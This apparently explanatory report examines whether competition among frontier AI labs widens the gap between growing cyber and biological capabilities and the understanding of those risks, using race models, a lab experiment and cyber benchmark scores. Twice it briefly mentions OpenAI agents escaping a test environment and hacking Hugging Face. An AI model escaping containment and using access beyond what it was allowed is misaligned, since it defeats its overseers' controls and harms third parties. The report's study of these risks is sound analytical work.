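# Competitive Pressure and the Gap Between Frontier AI Capabilities and the Understanding of Cyber and Biological Risks

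## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write prose and software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few companies can afford to build one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies that build them, called frontier labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, investment and staff, and governments increasingly see their progress as a matter of national strength. Their models have become better at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and at biological work that could help make either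 vaccines or weapons.

Many researchers, and some of the labs, argue that this competition is dangerous. They say competitive pressure pushes each lab to train and release more capable models as fast as it can. Competitive pressure here means the customers, investment, staff or strategic position a lab expects to lose if it moves more slowly than a rival. As models become more capable in general, they also get better at attacking computers and assisting biological weapons work, and these abilities grow faster than anyone learns how dangerous they are or how to make them safe. Labs under pressure also cut back the testing and protection that would narrow this gap. Serious harm therefore becomes more likely than it would be at a slower pace.

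People who otherwise disagree accept parts of this claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and called for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the incentives but would not trust Amodei to set the pace. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Their agreement makes the argument harder to dismiss as one company's marketing. The argument still combines separate propositions, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

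### The five links

Each of these can be true or false on its own:

1. Rivals gain from speed and bear only part of the risk.
2. The cyber and biological capabilities of frontier models are growing quickly.
3. Risk understanding grows more slowly. Risk understanding means knowledge of what a model can do, how much that helps someone cause harm, and whether the protections around it work.
4. Labs shorten or weaken safety work because of their rivals.
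5. This raises the chance of serious harm.

Labs bear only part of the risk from their models. This is an ordinary externality, the economic term for a cost that falls on outsiders. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, while the lab keeps the subscription revenue. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure, and add that a lab that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Labs can still lose money when their products cause harm, because customers can leave and victims can sue. It is uncertain how well existing liability law fits AI, because developers, application builders and users share responsibility, and victims may struggle to trace a harm to one design choice.

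The word "because" in the fourth link means that the lab would have decided differently without the rival. If a lab runs limited tests because good tests do not exist yet, or because it honestly judges the risk to be low, that does not support the argument. Outsiders rarely see enough of a lab's deliberations to tell whether a rival changed its decision.

The conclusion about harm does not follow even if the other four propositions are true. A model's dangerous ability causes harm only if someone has the motive and means to use it. For biological weapons, the means include equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures. Defenders can also use AI, so a software maker may find and repair a flaw before an attacker exploits it. When a lab takes a shortcut, the work it skipped might not have found any problem. The shortcut also matters less if a similar model is already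 available elsewhere. For this reason, some labs describe their risk tolerance in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that from existing models and other technology.

Showing that haste causes harm therefore takes different evidence, such as successful attacks aided by a model whose lab had put too little work into its safeguards, or measurements showing that a released model makes people much better at harmful tasks. Ideally, the evidence would also include a comparison with a world in which the labs moved more slowly, but nobody can observe that world, and a less careful developer might have taken the lead in it. Harm could also rise even if no lab cut corners, because nobody knew what a new model could do.

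### The competitors and what they stand to lose

The most visible contest in late 2026 is between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the initial public offering was the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) lists Google, a direct rival, among the buyers in a private share sale that accompanied the offering.

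OpenAI is still private, so its figures reach the public mostly through the press. Those used here come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so the comparison is rough.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | about $17 billion | $10 billion | The Straits Times |
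| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% | The Straits Times |
| Operating loss, same quarter | about one twenty-fourth of OpenAI's | more than $10.9 billion | EconoTimes, Landymore |
| Valuation | about $1.5 trillion at the share sale | $1.25 trillion in a private round still under way | EconoTimes, The Straits Times |
| Latest capital | $119.5 billion | a first $11 billion of that round | EconoTimes, The Straits Times |
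| Stock-market listing | November 2026 | put off until 2027 | EconoTimes, The Straits Times |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is in a comfortable position. Anthropic's quarterly growth had been above 140% one quarter earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue, the yearly total that its current sales pace implies, was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Anthropic told investors that its typical customer generated about nine times the revenue of the year before, so losing a customer to a rival this year means losing a much larger account next year.

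Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that money often leads directly to better models, and that the race is now between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, close to double OpenAI's share. Google makes its own chips and owns the cloud service, the models, and the search engine and phones through which people use them. It looks premature to write OpenAI off while ChatGPT still leads among consumers. Pejic treats Meta and SpaceX, whose model is Grok, as minor competitors. All of these companies also have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five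 years, and argues that labs can profit from that spending only by outpacing competitors.

A small test of what happens when labs talk about slowing down came in September 2026, when the heads of several labs called for it within days of one another. Martin noted in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that shares in AI companies fell that week. A week's share prices have many causes, however. Martin compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay the company's listing. If safety was the real reason, this restraint was costly, but OpenAI was losing money, so it had grounds to wait anyway.

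### Commercial and geopolitical competition

States also compete, and Bengio and colleagues say they face a trade-off similar to that of companies, between advancing AI at home and imposing safety measures that could slow it. Mills quotes a September 2026 post in which US President Donald Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

Competition between labs and competition between states need different remedies. A government can hold every lab in its territory to the same testing rules, so no lab loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying them. It cannot impose rules on another state, so it needs an agreement and a way to check that the other state keeps it. In practice, the two kinds of competition reinforce each other. A lab that dislikes a rule can argue that it helps foreign competitors, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to avoid restricting its labs. *Pacing the Frontier*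 (2026), signed by 1,386 lab employees, says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

### From training to release

Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and filter data, then pre-train a model on it, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and rewards. They then build it into a product with filters and tools, deploy it, and monitor and update it.

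Developers can rush almost any stage of this process. They filter training data early, and researchers have shown that removing some material can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A lab that skips filtering cannot easily go back to it, because the expensive part of training comes next. In post-training, developers alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until it meets their specifications, and a deadline can lead them to run fewer rounds or lower the specifications.

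Labs also use new models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. The public knows little about how labs test and protect these models during internal use, although they may be more capable than any released model. A model in internal use can take unintended actions or be stolen, so safety work scheduled for the weeks before release may come too late.

Commercial pressure is easiest to picture in those weeks, because testing delays the revenue from a finished product. The lab runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. It also checks the safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to prevent misuse or unauthorized action by the model. A hurried lab can give testers fewer days, let them examine an earlier version than the one it ships, or release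 the model before fixing the problems they found.

In a staged release, a lab gives selected users access to a model, or to its riskiest abilities, before the public or instead of the public. If the lab runs the model on its own servers, it can later tighten the filters or withdraw access, though this disrupts businesses that depend on the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a lab can't undo a mistake it made by releasing one in haste.

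### Safety frameworks, thresholds and uplift

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out in advance when an AI lab will add protections. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. The lab usually commits to applying stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the policy defines. Setting the rule early should make it harder to bend when a launch date is close. However, the lab still usually writes the threshold and judges whether its own model has crossed it, and there is limited evidence that the frameworks reduce risk in practice.

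OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, assigns a model "High" capability if the model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as High and turned on the corresponding safeguards for the first time. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence of the danger. This is evidence against the idea that competition always removes protections, because OpenAI added some while its rivals were releasing their own models. It also fits the idea that understanding lags behind capability, since OpenAI acted because it could not tell how dangerous its models were.

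Such a threshold is meant to measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have a model's help rather than only ordinary tools such as web search. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise using web search, and 15 of another 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is 5 percentage points. A model can have extensive dangerous knowledge and still provide little uplift if the same facts are easy to find online or if the hard part is manual work.

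### Why cyber and biological risks

Cyber and biological risks get special attention partly because the damage could reach far beyond the person using the model, and partly because the dangerous abilities are so close to the ones labs sell. Finding flaws is part of writing good software, and troubleshooting experiments with viruses is part of medical research. Competition to build the best AI programmer and scientific assistant therefore raises both risks without anyone intending it. Martin traces the alarm of September 2026 partly to an incident that summer, in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and partly to an Anthropic report on users who had tried to use Claude for research that could aid bioweapons.

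Measuring cyber risk has little in common with measuring biological risk. Cyberattacks happen every day, so they can be counted. Bengio and colleagues cite a source that found ransomware attacks on industrial organizations rose 87% in a year. Explaining attacks is harder than counting them, however. They judge that AI contributed little to that category of attack, and warn that observed increases can also come from better detection. Much of the damage from cyberattacks is repairable, because software makers issue fixes and victims restore their systems from backups. But data theft can't be undone, and an attack on a hospital can kill people.

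Biological attacks are rare, so researchers have almost no past events in which to look for a change. They also cannot run the decisive experiment, which would be to ask volunteers to try to make a weapon. That could break national law or an international treaty, and publishing the result could help would-be attackers. Researchers instead test people on harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the other relevant data is secret. A contagious agent, once released, might spread until no one could contain it.

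Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference, recommend different responses to harms that differ in this way. For harms that occur often and spread quickly, they prioritize prompt response and containment. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Everyday cybercrime fits the first category and a biological attack fits the second. Rushing a release has different consequences in each case. A lab that releases a model with weak cyber safeguards has a fair chance of finding out from the attacks that follow, and can then strengthen the safeguards, though only after people have been harmed. In biology, a lab learns very little from a year without attacks, because the model could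 be safe, or it could be dangerous and nobody has tried to misuse it yet.

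## Models and experiments on racing and safety

Labs' deliberations are mostly hidden, so researchers have studied indirectly how rivals affect safety decisions. They have built mathematical models of races and, more recently, paid volunteers to compete in experimental ones. A model can show when a lab would gain by cutting corners on safety, though not that any lab has done so. It can therefore help identify which facts about the AI industry are worth finding out.

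The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma, to which Martin compared the labs' position. Suppose two labs each earn 3 if both hold back and 1 if both hurry, but if only one hurries, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each lab earns more by hurrying, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or hurries (1 instead of 0). Both therefore hurry and earn 1, although both could have earned 3. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each lab still gains by breaking it.

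A small change in the payoffs produces a different game. If the lab that hurries alone earns only 2, perhaps because a disaster would ruin it too, then a lab does best to hold back when its rival holds back, though it still does best to hurry when its rival hurries. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game, in which the players lack confidence in each other. Inspections and shared information can supply that confidence, whereas a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties, so the right policy depends on which game the labs are in.

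### The size of the leader's margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build a single transformative AI, each of which can trade safety for speed. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety, so a winner with safety 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time. The losers' safety does not affect this probability.

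Teams differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on how the runner-up would respond. The leader's safety is s, its lead in capability is d and enmity is e.

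1. If the runner-up concedes, its payoff is (1 − e) × s, the value of a rival's safe win times the chance that the win is safe.
2. To win instead, the runner-up must make up the lead by giving up safety. It has to go just below s − d, and its payoff is then about s − d.
3. Overtaking pays if s − d is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s greater than d/e.
4. The leader prefers as much safety as it can have without losing. It therefore chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1.

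With enmity 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The runner-up has no reason to overtake, because overtaking and conceding are both worth 0.1 to it (for conceding, 0.2 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.2, which is better for it than the 0.12 it would get by conceding. Halving the lead to 0.2 lowers the leader's safety to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

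In this model, the danger comes from close races between teams that dislike each other. Extra teams increase the danger mainly by narrowing the gap between the top two. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random from some range, that gap averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger is greater when teams know their own and each other's capabilities than when they are guessing. For example, a team that knows it is just behind the leader also knows exactly how much safety it has to drop to get ahead.

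*To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) models a longer race in which developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work and copy whichever strategies succeed. The outcome depends heavily on the time needed to win. When developers can reach dominance soon, those who ignore precautions win, and society is worse off. But only some combinations of risk and timing create a conflict between private gain and the public good. In some of the model's long races, society would benefit from more risk-taking, and a rule that forced everyone to be careful would do harm.

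### More firms, and a bigger prize for speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the effect of dividing an industry's fixed total resources among more firms. According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), this fragmentation shifts resources toward speed. Because the total is fixed, the effect comes from rivalry and not from extra investment.

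In Gan's own model, every lab keeps its computing power when another lab enters the race. Each of three labs devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5. If any lab loses control of an AI, so that the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, the resulting catastrophe destroys what all the labs own.

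| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
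| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Delay helps in this model because safety research accumulates while capability stands still or moves slowly. The labs differ from a common rule in how much safety they demand in return for a month's delay. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A lab racing against others demands

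N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, r the discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the odds to a month's head start, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan's values are 3, 0.25%, 0.075 and one half. The first term comes to 0.75% and the second to 7.5%, so a racing lab refuses any delay that cuts the hazard by less than about 8.3 points a month. That is 33 times the demand under a common rule.

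The two terms represent different problems. The first is a milder form of the externality described in section 1, since a lab that speeds up endangers three labs' fortunes but weighs only its own. The second is the contest, in which a lab that slows down improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize. Gan tries to measure how much each contributes to the 69-point gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count the full hazard of its own research, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, but no single percentage is right because the two forces multiply each other, which makes the contest's share depend on the order of removal.

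The contest's share also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the share falls to 69% if the contest is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, or 44% on average. At that level the externality matters slightly more than the prize.

The 18-month figure is an input that Gan took, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ to the value that makes this share their best choice. The model's own results are the 69-month figure and the explanation of the gap. Some of these results persist when the inputs change. With a 36-month takeoff, for instance, a common rule still lengthens the period to 84 months. But if the takeoff lasts less than about 13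 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed share.

The second limit is a problem because Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan replies that the risk conditional on a fast takeoff should be higher than the unconditional risk, which is reasonable, but nobody has measured either. At 5 to 10%, labs in the model would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a prize for being first. The common rule also looks strange, because it nearly halts capability research for almost six years. Labs accept this partly because the model leaves out the revenue and benefits that better AI systems would bring in the meantime. The direction of Gan's result is believable, but the ratio of 18 to 69 is much too sensitive to the model's assumptions to use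 as a forecast.

In the model, if one lab alone slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement expected if the rule bound every lab. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% but remains free to race, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs use part of the added safety to go faster. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk is 4.1%. For this reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace, to have little effect on speed.

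In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead of the others. Each lab's research then moves a shared frontier, and its effects on hazard and timing reach every lab in the same proportion. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this because findings come out with a delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what domestic labs publish. Criminals could also read published findings on cyber and biological risks. The model includes nobody who could misuse a finding, so it offers no support for publishing dangerous capabilities or releasing open-weight models that have them.

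### Whether restraint can last

Real labs watch each other and adjust, unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, which decide only once, and Gan's labs, which choose a constant share. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to what the other has done. A safety threshold, which could stand for progress in alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

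Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In racing, both firms develop at full speed all the time. In pacing, firms that are level advance together with the safety threshold, and a leader may stop to let safety and its rival catch up. A pattern can last only if neither firm gains by departing from it alone, which makes it an equilibrium. Which patterns qualify depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number that summarizes the disaster risk from racing onward from the threshold:

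- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

The speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed, is g. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at rate β. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. An effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so either pattern can last.

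In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. This is an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. The loss that deters a firm from pacing can be tiny. In the same example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the labs are in this range, a credible signal that the others will hold back could be enough to persuade a lab to do the same, and a lab that says it would slow down if its rivals did may well be sincere.

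Greater danger makes restraint easier in this model, because a disaster would ruin the firms too. Patient firms also find restraint easier, since the worst risks of a race come late. A lab whose investors need quick returns is therefore a poor partner for an agreement. Faster safety progress favors pacing, but firms may still race even when safety advances at close to the maximum development speed.

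Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a rival learns of a firm's progress only at deployment, after a fixed lag. The firm can then break an agreement and race unnoticed until the lag has passed. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead it can keep. Pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, and survives any lag above the upper one. Between the two cutoffs, if the hazard never climbs too high, pacing lasts only when the lag is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the labs, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag.

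This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information makes races more dangerous. The models differ in what a team can do with the information. In the older model, teams make a single choice and use what they know to work out how much safety they can drop. In the newer one, they can respond to a breach, and the prospect of a response deters breaches. Frontier labs release AI systems every few months, so the newer model probably fits their situation better. That would change if one lab came to believe its next system would settle the race.

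### A laboratory race

People do not always behave as equilibrium models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analyzed the later choices of 338 of them. Each participant represented a company in a technological race against another participant.

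In each round, the two players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved a player's company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each round also earned them 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

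Only the winner of a race could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe a third of the time therefore faced a 20% risk.

These rules reward occasional Unsafe choices more than frequent ones. In a nine-round race in the 90% group against someone who always plays Safe, playing Safe throughout gives a tie and 59 units. A single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 units, while playing Unsafe in every round gives an expected 12. So it isn't surprising that people often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was high.

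Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they raced. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the experimenters added later.

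The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up patterns by chance. The clearest is that players tended to match their opponent's previous choice. In a model without interactions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this is only an association, because each choice depends on everything earlier in the race.

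The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The estimated effect was in the opposite direction among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, and weakly so in the simpler model without interactions. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, although it may well do so.

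A more basic limit is that every volunteer had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people behave without competition. The setback also hurt only the winner, while the worry about AI is mostly about harm to others. And volunteers playing for £2 have little in common with a company board. The copying result is still suggestive, because it matches the common complaint that each AI lab justifies its haste by pointing to the others. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the broad pattern in a simulated population of players who copy successful strategies. Under strong selection, always playing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start Safe and then copy.

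### When competition rewards caution

Competition can also make products safer. If buyers can tell which product is safer and would themselves be harmed by a failure, the safer company gains customers. A bank that uses an AI agent to write software cares whether the agent leaks its data or deletes its files, so a lab that prevents such failures is more likely to win its business. The bank has much less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital, and would find this hard to check. Customers therefore give labs a stronger incentive to make models reliable than to prevent misuse.

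*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models when two competing firms release too early and when they hold back. Each firm has a product that may be unsafe. The firm can release it at once, or test it privately for one period and then decide. A safe product earns a profit, and an unsafe one causes a disaster for which the firm pays part of the damage. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market later. The two products may share the same flaws, since labs build their models in similar ways.

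In a numerical example, private testing would catch any danger, and the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1 in liability, and the chance that the products are unsafe is 52%. Releasing without a test then has an expected value of 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04 in the first period, so the firms would do best if both waited. But if a firm that moves first keeps 70% of the market instead of 50%, moving first is worth an extra 0.2 in the next period when the products are safe, or 0.096 on average. This gain exceeds the loss, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each releases an untested product whatever the other does and both end up poorer than if they had waited.

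Small changes in the assumptions change this result. If the first mover keeps only 55% of the market, the expected gain is 0.024. That is too little for a firm to release alone, but enough for it to release if its rival does, because two firms that release together also share the loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". If the first mover keeps 70% but liability for an unsafe product is 1.4 instead of 1, the expected loss grows to 0.248, and each firm waits whatever the other does.

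Competition can even make firms delay release longer than they would if they acted together. This happens when private testing is poor and the products have similar flaws. Each firm then learns more from watching its rival's release than from its own tests, so it would rather let the rival go first. Choi and colleagues treat this as a distortion too, because somebody has to release a product before anyone can learn from it. In a version of their model where the danger varies, firms release too early if the risk is low and wait too long if it is higher. If the risk is very high, no firm releases early, whether or not they compete.

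Liability appears to be the most direct way to give firms a financial reason to be cautious. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm's interests match society's when it bears the total harm divided by 1 plus the ratio of consumer benefit to profit. If a disaster costs society 100 and consumers gain three times as much from a safe product as the firm does, the firm should pay 25. It should pay less than the full amount because it also receives only part of the benefit. This aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but they can still race for market share. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest also weakening the first-mover advantage and, where that isn't possible, direct regulation similar to the EU AI Act.

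The formula leaves out the difficulty of tracing a harm to one lab's choices. It also leaves out the fact that a lab cannot pay more than it owns, so outsiders would bear most of the cost of a very large disaster, however strict the law.

The Toulouse model leaves out reputation, which could work like liability imposed by customers if people blame the lab involved. Competition would then increase the penalty, because customers could switch to another lab, which they couldn't do under a monopoly. If people blame AI in general, all labs share the loss, and each has the same weak incentive as in Gan's model. A lab that can show its safeguards are better would gain from publishing the evidence, so independent tests are valuable to careful labs as well as to the public.

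### How well the models fit cyber and biological misuse

Most of these models describe a race toward a single decisive event, in which a disaster would ruin the competitors along with everyone else. Misuse of today's AI systems differs in several ways, most of which weaken the incentives for safety.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of a race, only the winner's safety matters. An attacker, however, can use any released model that is good enough, and will tend to pick the one with the weakest safeguards. If three labs each release a model with an independent 10% chance of enabling a serious attack, the chance that at least one does so is about 27%. A leader with a comfortable margin can be careful, but this doesn't protect anyone if a lab in third place sells a slightly weaker model without filters or, in the extreme case, releases an open-weight one. The safety of the trailing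 labs, which has no effect in the 2016 model, may then matter most. Gan's model is closer to this situation because a catastrophe can start at any lab.

Who bears the harm matters even more. In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, labs have reason to slow down only because a disaster would destroy their own profits. Misuse would mostly hurt people with no stake in any lab. If only one disaster in ten ruined the labs and outsiders bore the other nine, then under Gan's formula the labs would demand ten times as much safety for each month of delay. Even with no prize for speed, three labs acting separately would refuse any delay that cut the hazard by less than 7.5 points per month of delay, which is nearly as high as the threshold in the full race. Labs acting together under a common rule would demand 2.5 points instead of 0.25.

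The same change undoes the more hopeful result of Fudenberg and Koh. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 from their example, pacing is possible. If only one disaster in ten ended the firms' profits, their effective hazard would be 0.09, and only racing would remain. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took social losses into account. For misuse, an agreement among labs would therefore be a weaker remedy than these models suggest, because the labs could agree on a pace that suits them but still leaves outsiders exposed. Liability or regulation would have to make the labs account for outsiders' losses.

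Cyberattacks are frequent, so a lab whose model is repeatedly used in them can lose customers and face lawsuits long before anything catastrophic happens. This gives labs a reason to be cautious. The Toulouse paper assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one bad period, which is fairly realistic for a model that runs on the lab's own servers.

That paper's model fits biology badly because it assumes that an unsafe product always causes a disaster in its first period, so a period without one proves that the product is safe. In biology, a year without an attack is weak evidence of safety. A lab therefore learns little by waiting for a rival to release first, and customers and courts have nothing to react to until an attack happens.

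## How fast AI's ability to attack computer systems has grown

How much a rushed release matters depends on what the model can do. This is easier to test in cybersecurity than in biology, because testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer. The isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Labs and government institutes have run many such tests since 2025, and the results leave little doubt that models' ability to attack computer systems is growing quickly, though the effect on actual victims is harder to establish.

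### What the tests measure

An attacker first needs a flaw in the target's software. It may be a published flaw that the victim has not yet fixed, or a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and that has no fix. The attacker then needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain access or control. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning one into an exploit has traditionally taken rare skill. The attacker then carries out the intrusion itself, which can take dozens of steps from the first compromised machine to the data or systems the attacker wants to steal or disrupt.

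Different tests cover different parts of this work. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model solves self-contained security puzzles and proves it by retrieving a hidden string of text, the flag. The benchmark CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether it can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole intrusion. A high score on one test does not guarantee a high score on another, and most tests leave out the people and tools that would defend a real network.

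### OpenAI's early scores

The most quoted early figures come from capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialized in programming, scored 76% in November.

Those numbers can overstate how reliably a model succeeds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the November test used public challenges of professional difficulty, and a model got credit for a challenge if any of 12 attempts succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would get credit about 72% of the time.

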